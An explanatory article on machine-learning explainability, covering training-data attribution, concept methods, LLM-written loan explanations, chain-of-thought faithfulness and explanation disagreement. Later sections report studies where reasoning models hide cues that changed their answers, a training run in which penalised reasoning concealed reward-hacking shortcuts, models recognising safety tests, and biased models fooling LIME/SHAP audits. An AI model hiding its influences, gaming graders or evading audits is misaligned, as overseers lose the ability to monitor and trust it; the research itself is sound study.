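Measuring the influence of training examples can reveal a fault that the model's coefficients do not. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using records of about 20,000 people. They deliberately removed 20 of the 24 young children from the records, and three of the four who remained had returned. The model then made many mistakes about children, but 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child. When Koh and Liang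 calculated how much each patient in the records had influenced one of these mistakes, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### Why the estimate breaks down in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. This holds for the hospital model, a logistic regression. A deep network's loss has many low points and flat stretches, and training usually stops before reaching a low point. H has no inverse when the loss is flat in some direction, so researchers add a small constant to H, called *damping*.

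This changes what the formula estimates. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the result approximates the effect of reweighting a case while a penalty keeps the network's weights and predictions close to their present values. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) developed this interpretation. The estimate therefore does not show how retraining would change the network.

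*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence-function estimates with the results of actual retraining. For a hard test image of a handwritten digit, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

Some of this failure comes from the comparison itself. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model a little longer on the *same* data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a small network many times with different random starting points, and the effect of one case showed up only in the averages across runs.

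### Current methods

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the noise from random choices in training by fixing all of them. This lets them estimate how this particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how a new one would turn out on average. Their method treats the weight on each training case as an adjustable number and follows the gradient of the final loss back through every training step, without needing the Hessian. When they removed random sets of 1% of the images and retrained, MAGIC's predictions of the new losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, while earlier methods reached 0.25.

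Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran the same kind of test on GPT-2, a small language model that they had trained further on Wikipedia text. They compared predictions with 400 retrained models:

| Method | How it works | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Follows the gradient through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates this in a few segments of training | 0.39 |
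| EK-FAC | Applies the influence formula to the finished model, with an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Applies a similar formula to compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is accurate but takes a lot of computation, because each prediction needs its own pass back through training. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by tracing mixtures of predictions and estimating the individual influences from them. In tests reported in *dattri-LLM* (2026), MAGIC also needed more memory than one large graphics processor has for a model with 7 billion parameters.

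The method can also fail over a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the gradients grew until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Limiting that growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with retraining was about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

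Even these accurate rankings applied to only one run. With a different random seed, the same blocks of text had almost unrelated ranks. Patterns for whole types of data were more stable. After all the worked examples were removed from one stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. Developers can therefore identify the kind of data a skill depends on more reliably than the individual texts.

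An influential text may also differ from the one a person would expect. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern from the training data and confirmed that a model trained without them did worse. They then tested whether influence methods picked out those sentences when applied to the full model. Up to 86% of the ten most influential examples had the pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for sentences like "The boy hurt himself". Many of the others were still related, such as "The boy hurt his knee".

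Finding relevant examples was harder for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top examples mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. A user who wants a source for a fact would do better to search for a text that states it.

### Testing for a concept inside a network

Examples leave readers to work out what the cases have in common, and they may guess wrong. Concept methods start with a property that people already have a word for. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how sensitive a network's output is to such a property. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether "striped" matters to a network's recognition of zebras, a developer would:

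1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activity of one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped set, is the concept's vector, v.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activity moved slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(a) · v. Here a is the layer's activity for x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns a into the score.
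5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer produces two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with the gradient (5, 1) has a sensitivity of 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8, so more "striped" activity would raise its zebra score. A photograph with the gradient (2, −4) has a sensitivity of −2. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is 0.9.

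Any direction produces some score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the test with different random photographs and check that the concept's scores differ reliably from those of meaningless directions. A reliable difference doesn't prove that the direction means "striped", because it may partly mean "grass" if all the striped examples are animals on grass. The score also counts a tiny positive sensitivity as much as a large one. Like a plain gradient, it would miss the stripes in the capped zebra network.

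TCAV can test only concepts that someone thought to collect examples of. The next section covers methods that translate a network's internal activity into text without needing a predefined list of concepts.

### Deciding from named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts scores for human concepts from the input, then computes the decision from those scores. Suppose the bank's software reads scanned bank statements, predicts H, S and M, and puts them into the loan formula. If it misses Carla's savings account, it will give her 30 points and refuse her the loan. An officer who notices the error can change S from 0 to 1, which raises her score to 60 and gets her the loan.

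Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that such corrections also let experts give the model information. A radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be very hard to do by editing pixels.

The main objection is *leakage*, in which the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Suppose the software gives savings a score of 0.8 for people in the wealthy district and 0.7 for people elsewhere. An officer would read both as "probably has savings", but the part that makes the decision could learn to favour 0.8. The bank would then be using the district without showing it. An officer who corrected 0.7 to 1 would also erase the information about the district, so the decision might change for a reason unrelated to savings.

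### Measuring and reducing leakage

One measure, which *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, compares each predicted concept ĉ with its true value c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct answer y (not the Hessian or Ana's income), and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. If y is the bank's decision and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, knowing whether someone has savings removes only about 5% of the uncertainty. If the decimals of the savings score revealed the decision completely, the leakage would be 0.95.

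Another test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels no longer describe the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance (10% with ten classes). *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and found no sign of leakage in its own model, but strong leakage in a bottleneck whose concepts came from an automatic method instead of human labels.

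A low leakage score isn't enough to show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for one that represents each concept with a longer list of numbers. A third design scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

The simplest fix is to round each concept to yes or no before the decision, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This removes the decimals that could carry extra information, but it discards the model's uncertainty about the concept. Developers can also train the decision part on the true concept values, so it never learns to use the decimals. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a penalty for extra information during training, which consistently reduced leakage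 on three image datasets.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against removing all leakage, because a list of concepts is rarely complete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list leaves out scales. A bottleneck with little leakage and only 22 concepts identified birds correctly 47.6% of the time. A version with 500 extra, unnamed numbers reached 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good. Its training penalised wrong answers when all the concepts had their true values, which taught it to respond properly to corrections. Its five largest weights for each species overlapped almost completely with those of the bottleneck without the extra numbers.

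These results show that users can correct a model despite leakage. But users still don't know what the 500 numbers contain, and those numbers account for much of the gain in accuracy. The gain may justify this when the model identifies birds, but in a loan model the unnamed numbers could encode an applicant's ethnicity, and a loan officer who checked every named concept would not find it. A lender whose concepts are incomplete would do better to look for the missing ones and add them as named concepts.

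## Explanations written in ordinary language

Named concepts, attributions and counterfactuals all have to be put into words before Ana can read them. If her letter includes the sentence "The main reason for our decision was your missed payment," four different processes could have produced it, and she couldn't tell from the wording which one did.

A bank may generate a written explanation of a loan decision in several ways. A program may insert the name of the top-ranked feature into a fixed sentence, as MYCIN did with its rules. A language model may turn a table of attributions into prose. A text generator may be trained on old letters to produce what loan officers usually write about similar applications. The bank may also have a language model make the decision and then write its own reasons.

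| Where the text comes from | What ties it to the model that decided | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A template filled from computed results | The program copies the results unchanged | The results themselves may mislead |
| A language model wording computed results | Anyone can compare the text with the results | The text may change the results or add to them |
| A generator trained on human reasons | Only the pattern of which reasons people gave in which cases | The text may suit the case but be false of the model |
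| A language model explaining its own decision | The same network produced both | The text may leave out what influenced the decision |

### From attributions to a letter

Researchers use the word *narrative* for a short text that a language model writes from computed results. Producing one takes four steps:

1. Compute the attributions, a counterfactual or both.
2. List the strongest features in a table, with their values and attributions. Add the score, the threshold and the reference case.
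3. Give the table to a language model, describe the reader, and tell it to use nothing else.
4. Compare the text with the table and send it back if they disagree.

With the average of all eight kinds of applicant as the reference, Ana's table has −15 for the missed payment, −12.5 for savings and +12.5 for income. A good letter would be:

> Your application scored 30 points, and we approve scores of 60 or more. The average across all kinds of applicant is 45. Compared with that average, your missed payment took off 15 points and your lack of savings took off 12.5, while your high income added 12.5. If you had savings and everything else were the same, you would have scored 60 and we would have approved the loan.

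A bad letter might be:

> We refused your loan mainly because you have no savings. Your income also counted against you. Your missed payment shows that you have difficulty managing money.

The bad letter puts savings first, although the missed payment has the largest attribution. It also counts income against Ana, when income counted in her favour. The last sentence invents a cause: the model contains nothing about managing money, and Ana missed the payment because she was in hospital. The letter still reads smoothly because every sentence supports a refusal.

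The last sentence of the good letter needs a separate calculation. A language model given only the attributions might produce a letter saying that savings would add 12.5 points and bring Ana's score to 42.5. Savings would actually add 30 points, which would get her the loan.

### Checking the letter against the numbers

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automates the comparison. One language model reads the narrative and records each feature's rank, sign and value, leaving the value blank if the text doesn't give one. The system compares these entries with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches. A second language model looks up the correct entries and turns them into instructions for a rewrite. For Ana's bad letter, the comparison would be:

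| Feature | Rank in the letter | Rank in the table | Sign in the letter | Sign in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1 | Joint 2 | − | − |
| Income | 2 | Joint 2 | − | + |
| Missed payment | 3 | 1 | − | − |

This check catches the wrong order and the wrong sign, but the claim about managing money has no row in the table, so it could remain after the rewrite. To catch invented causes, a checker has to list every claim in the text and look for support for each one in the table. Claims about what would have changed the decision are easier to check, because the bank can run its model on the changed case.

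The checker can make mistakes too. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested one by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before a language model wrote the narratives, so the narratives were bound to misstate the original values. The checker flagged all of them. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives written from correct tables or by people, and seven of those eight did contain errors.

Language models are better at copying a feature's value than at reporting its sign, meaning whether it raised or lowered the score. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that every model tested stated at least 90% of feature values correctly on every dataset. Of the sign errors, 86% presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the adverse decision, as the bad letter does with Ana's income. Signs were least accurate on German credit data, where having no checking account,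 no known savings or a "critical" credit history could improve an applicant's score. These facts sound unfavourable, and the language models often described them that way. GPT-4o mini ranked the checking account first regardless of its SHAP rank.

The study identifies two causes of these errors. The language model sometimes writes what would be typical instead of what is in the table, and it sometimes changes facts so that they better support the refusal. Both make a narrative less faithful but more plausible, so a reader is unlikely to notice. Some groups also get more errors than others, because the errors occur with particular feature values that are more common in those groups. If young applicants more often have no savings, for example, they will more often get a letter that is wrong about savings.

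A template can't make these errors, so a bank has little reason to use anything else for a short refusal letter about three features. A language model is more useful when there are many features to combine or when readers need different levels of detail, but then the bank needs the checks.

### Answering follow-up questions

Ana can't ask a letter what would have happened if her income had been lower. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced in 2022, answers such questions in a chat. A language model translates the question into a command in a small formal language. The command may call for a prediction, an attribution or a counterfactual. A program runs it and puts the result into a template, so the numbers in the answer come from running the decision model.

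If Ana asks "Would I have got the loan with savings?", the command changes S to 1 and runs the model again. Ana then learns that she would have scored 60 and been approved. This would let applicants ask the what-if questions that Huang and Grote recommend. It also handles far more phrasings than MYCIN did.

Translating the question into a command is the step most likely to fail. Suppose Ana asks whether the bank would approve someone who had paid on time but earned less. The right command changes both features, which gives 40 points and a refusal. If the translation omits the lower income, the program changes only the payment record, gets 60 points and replies "yes", which is the correct answer to a different question. A reply that restates the question the program answered, such as "With a clean record and the same high income, you would have been approved", lets her spot the mistake.

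A general chatbot with no connection to the bank's model can hold the same conversation just as fluently, but it would have to answer from what it has learned about banks in general.

### Reasons learned from people

*Rationale generation* explains a system's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI* describes how its author and colleagues treated this as a translation problem. They trained a neural network on people's explanations so that it could translate an AI agent's actions into plain English. They first scored the output on standard measures for machine translation, then ran two user studies on whether people found the rationales plausible. Both evaluations gave good results, but neither shows that a rationale accurately explains the agent's behaviour.

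A bank could train such a generator on its officers' old refusal letters. If the officers mostly cited low income, the generator might cite Ana's income too, even if she was refused for another reason, and the sentence would sound just like an officer's. Such an error is harmless in a game, where a player only wants a rough idea of what a computer opponent is doing, but in a refusal letter it would give Ana a false reason for the decision.

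Users may also need something other than better rationales. The same article describes a company whose AI system helped security analysts find firewall ports that people had forgotten to close. The system was accurate and explained its advice, but analysts hardly used it, and the team's director thought it needed better rationales. Interviews and observation showed that analysts ignored it because they would be blamed if it was wrong and had no legitimate way to contest its advice. They wanted to see what colleagues had done with similar recommendations. They used the system much more once it showed them this, although the article gives no figures.

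### Asking a language model for its own reasons

If a language model decides on Ana's loan, the bank can ask it why. Many current models also write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Reasoning models* are trained to do this at length. The working can affect the answer, so it is more closely linked to the decision than a rationale written afterwards. But parts of the input can affect the answer without appearing in the working.

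The *hint test* looks for such omissions by planting an influence that the tester knows about:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that favours a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cue's answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

For loans, the cue could be a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the note turned 40 approvals into refusals and the reasoning acknowledged it in 10 of them, the acknowledgment rate would be 25%. In the other 30, a reader would see reasons about income or savings and not learn that the note had changed the decision.

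Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Turpin's team added cues, such as answers suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these systematically changed models' answers while the written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two early reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

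Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 exam questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers. One language model, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

A second method of scoring gave 82.6%. It searched for telltale phrases, then sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The two methods differ most on the professor:

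| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged (single judge) | Acknowledged (phrases and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

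The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the professor's view. The judge could therefore reject reasoning that the search had counted, if it mentioned the opinion but argued for the same answer on other grounds. The judge's stricter standard is better for a refused applicant, because a passing mention of the manager's note would not tell her that the note decided her case.

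The rates also depend on the cues. Young's judge gave DeepSeek-R1 an acknowledgment rate of 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit cues, and also to possible changes in the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Chance may also lower the rates. Young asked each question only once without a cue, and on a hard question a model might have switched answers anyway, in which case its reasoning would have had no influence to report. This matters most for weak cues, such as the one about an earlier conversation.

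Even if a model reports planted hints at a high rate, that is little evidence of whether it reports influences that nobody planted. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Users may see only the final answer, which is less informative than the working. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the cue in the working about 87.5% of the time and in the answer 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split across 10,506 cases where a cue changed the answer. The cue appeared only in the working in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompts asked the models to select an answer, not to list their influences, so some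 of these omissions may just be brevity.

### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

Penalising a model for writing an unwanted plan in its reasoning may lead it to follow the plan without writing it down. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high grade without doing the task properly, accidentally also covered the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

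*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a small run, not part of any production model, in which Google penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving better. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

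At the end of that run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, which made it useful for monitoring, where it is enough that the text often reveals a problem. Ana needs more, because she has only one decision to ask about and can't tell whether her explanation leaves something out.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

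### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to read the network's internal activity, the lists of numbers called *activations*, instead of its own account. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates these into sentences, using three copies of the same language model:

1. The first copy stays unchanged and supplies an activation.
2. The second, the *verbaliser*, turns the activation into text.
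3. The third, the *reconstructor*, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the original ones.

The reconstructor can do well only if the text carries information about the activation, so the method needs no examples of correct explanations. However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards text that is faithful or easy to interpret. A false sentence can still help to reconstruct the activation. In one example, the verbaliser generated a description of the input that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the input did not contain. Such an invention might still convey the right general theme.

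Anthropic used the method to check whether Claude models represent a safety test as a test when their written reasoning doesn't mention it. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the translated text showed signs 16% of the time that the model represented the scenario as a test, though the models never wrote this themselves. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that the verbaliser doesn't mention tests at random. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, and it might infer from the activation that the scene looks artificial even if the original model didn't use that fact.

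A harder trial used a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motive only 12% to 15% of the time with the translations, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

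The *Jacobian lens* is a simpler tool that reads out individual concepts instead of sentences. It measures how small changes in a middle layer affect later parts of the network, and averages these effects over many positions in many texts. If someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a good lens would show "France" in the middle layers before the answer "Paris" appears. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved the lens by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version found intermediate concepts like "France" more reliably, though they call the work preliminary.

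Lindsey reports that translating a network's activity into text is proving easier than fully explaining its mechanisms, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the translations rather than single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other means. If a translation for Ana's file mentioned her district, the bank could test whether it mattered by changing only the district and seeing whether the model still refused her.

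## Whether an explanation is true of the model

Changing an applicant's district and running the model again is a test of faithfulness. Any explanation can be tested this way once someone works out what it implies about the model's output for other inputs. "The missed payment took off 30 points" implies that Ana would score 60 without it, which is true. "Your income counted against you" implies that she would score more with a low income, but she would score only 10.

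Attributions are harder to test because it is less clear what a list of numbers implies about the model. Researchers mostly test them by deleting the features with the largest attributions, comparing the attributions with a known answer, or trying to predict the model's behaviour from them. The sanity checks for saliency maps and the hint test for written reasoning are narrower, since each is designed to detect one particular failure.

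### Testing an attribution

A *deletion test* replaces the top-ranked features with neutral values and measures how far the output moves. If those features were important, it should move a lot. The result depends on which values are treated as neutral. Setting Ana's savings to "none" changes nothing because she has none, while setting them to "some" adds 30 points. Deletion also creates unrealistic cases, so accuracy may drop only because the model was not trained on such inputs.

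A version called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with unrealistic inputs by training a new model on the altered data:

1. Average the attributions over many cases to rank the features.
2. Replace the top 5% of features with their average values, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the features. The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

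But the retrained model can rely on different features from the model that needed explaining. If the bank's records include a district that always matches income, the retrained model can use the district once income is removed. Its accuracy then stays the same, so ROAR doesn't recognize a correct ranking. ROAR also tests one ranking for everybody, so it can't show whether Ana's own explanation was right.

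In a *synthetic test*, the tester writes a formula, generates data from it, trains a model on the data and compares the attributions with the formula. The formula provides a known answer for each case, but it describes the data, and the model may have learned something else, such as to use a meaningless feature.

A *prediction test* measures how well someone who has only the explanation can predict the model's output for new or altered cases. This test is the closest to how people use explanations, but it needs a rule for interpreting them, such as "a positive attribution means raising the feature raises the score". If the predictions fail, the attributions may still be correct answers to a different question.

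### A benchmark with known answers

Katakam compared five attribution methods on three synthetic tasks. Each had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the answer. One formula was a weighted sum, one used curves and squares, and one depended mainly on products of two features. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the true ones:

| Method | Weighted sum | Curves and squares | Products |
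|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies each feature's distance from its average by the gradient, after filtering out directions in which the network's gradients are weak across the training data. It led in seven of nine comparisons, which included two other measures. In the other two comparisons, LIME was better at finding the most important features in the weighted sum, and SHAP was better by 0.001 on the curves and squares. LIME came second when the formula was linear and last when it was not, so a ranking of methods from one task may not hold for another.

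The benchmark defines the true attribution as the formula's slope multiplied by the distance from the average, which resembles how AGOP-IxG works. This resemblance can't fully explain AGOP-IxG's lead, because gradient × input has the same form and did badly. The benchmark also ignores signs, so a method that counted Ana's high income against her wouldn't score lower for it.

On two real datasets, the ROAR results were too close to show which method was best. Integrated gradients came first for predicting income, where AGOP-IxG came last, and LIME came first for predicting credit-card default. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. The results could also be close because other features can replace almost anything removed, which would make even a poor ranking look about as good as the best one. On the income data, the retrained models averaged between 78.8%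 and 80.1% accuracy as up to half the features were removed, compared with 81.5% for the original model.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares measures of faithfulness for explanations of tabular models and finds that the measures conflict, which leaves a user with no clear way to choose an explanation method.

### How often explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

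The team turned these answers into six measures. Two explanations of Ana's score illustrate them. LIME with a width of 0.75 gives −30 for the missed payment, +27.1 for savings and +22.9 for income. Shapley values, with a reference applicant who has savings, a low income and a missed payment, give +30 for income, −20 for savings and 0 for the missed payment. The first four measures below use each explanation's top two features, and the other two use all three.

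| Measure | What it counts | Ana's two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
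| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models of criminal risk, credit, news topics and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which five features were most important, but there were only seven features, so any two top-five lists would share at least three.

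Disagreement was worse for text. When a network sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether a feature was a patch of the image or a single pixel. LIME and KernelSHAP, which rated patches, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rated pixels.

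In a second study, 25 people chose between pairs of explanations that the team had picked because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and gradient × input in 7.0%. Common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%), and a better match with intuition (32%), which favors plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful to the model.

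The study is often cited for its finding that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve them. That figure comes from 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two suggested using measures such as fidelity.

### Do the methods answer the same question?

Ana's two explanations differ sharply, but they don't contradict each other, and both describe the bank's formula correctly. LIME's +27.1 estimates how much having savings would add to her score. The Shapley value of −20 is how much her lack of savings lowered her score compared with a reference applicant who has savings. The missed payment gets 0 in the Shapley list because the reference applicant also missed a payment.

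Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that something similar is true of eight common methods. Each one finds the simple model g that minimises

E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

where f is the model, x₀ is the case and ξ is a random change to it. The loss ℓ measures how far f and g differ on the changed case. The methods differ only in the changes they make and in the loss. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off, with different weights, and compare outputs. SmoothGrad adds noise and compares slopes. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole case towards zero and also compares slopes. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not fit this description.

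Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a simple explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error possible for an equally simple explanation. For the loan model, that minimum is 5 points, because the best linear fit is off by 5 for all eight kinds of applicant. The narrow fit for Ana, 40 + 20H + 30S − 30M, has no error for her and her closest neighbours but is 20 points too high for low earners with savings. Which fit is better depends on which applicants the explanation is meant to cover.

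Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured may therefore not be about the model. Two explanations disagree about the model only if they imply different outputs for the same input, which can be checked by running the model on that input. But a reader who gets only a ranking of features can't work out what outputs it implies. Explanations can also differ when they answer the same question, since two runs of KernelSHAP can name different main features for the same applicant.

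*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control the amount of disagreement between explanation methods when they train the model. This spares them surprises, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because two methods can miss the same thing. Katakam also points out that judging methods by whether they agree is circular.

### Harmless explanations for a biased model

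In 2020, Dylan Slack and other researchers showed that LIME and SHAP can produce harmless-looking explanations for a model that discriminates against real people. Both methods rely on artificial cases, which a model may treat differently from real ones. The explanation can then accurately describe how the model treats the artificial cases but not how it treats real applicants. An auditor who reads only the explanations would miss the bias, so auditors also need to compare the model's decisions about real applicants.

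### What an explanation rules out

An applicant who gets a correct explanation from an honest bank may still learn nothing reliable about how the bank's model treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues prove this for several explanation methods, using a precise definition of an informative explanation.

Suppose Ana knows only that the bank has a fixed decision for each of the eight kinds of applicant. After the bank refuses her, 2⁷ = 128 sets of decisions are still possible for the other seven kinds. If the bank adds that it would have approved her with savings, 64 remain, so she has learned something about the model that she could not have learned from the refusal alone.

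In the general definition, F is the set of models that the recipient considers possible. F_predict contains the models in F that give the same output for this case, and F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the same explanation is also correct. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other cases, the models in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of outputs than those in F_predict. An explanation can therefore rule out some models without being informative. For example, a decision tree has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so learning that the gradient is zero excludes only trees that split exactly at the applicant's values, and the remaining trees can still produce every pattern.

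The eight-row table is unusually small. For features that can take any value, such as an amount of savings, two models can share a counterfactual and treat almost everyone differently. The bank told the refused applicant, who had $4,000 in her account, that $14,000 would be enough. Model A approves everyone with at least $14,000. Model B gives high scores only in a narrow range around $14,000 and refuses everyone outside it. Both models refuse her at $4,000 and would approve her at $14,000, so the bank's statement is true of both.

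If savings vary continuously and any number of other applicants are chosen at random, none of them will have exactly $14,000. The bump can then be narrow enough to miss them all, so Model B refuses every one. The same construction works for any other pattern of approvals and refusals among these applicants, so the counterfactual doesn't rule out any pattern.

The proofs for other methods also change a model where the sample won't reveal it. For gradients, a tiny change in the model's output around the applicant's inputs can produce any slope. SHAP depends on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a tiny leaf that contains no such inputs, and so change their outputs without changing the applicant's attributions. An anchor with 95% precision allows exceptions, which could include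 anyone in the sample.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Slopes are limited and can't change too fast |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function or any decision tree | The tree has limited depth, or no closer counterfactual exists |
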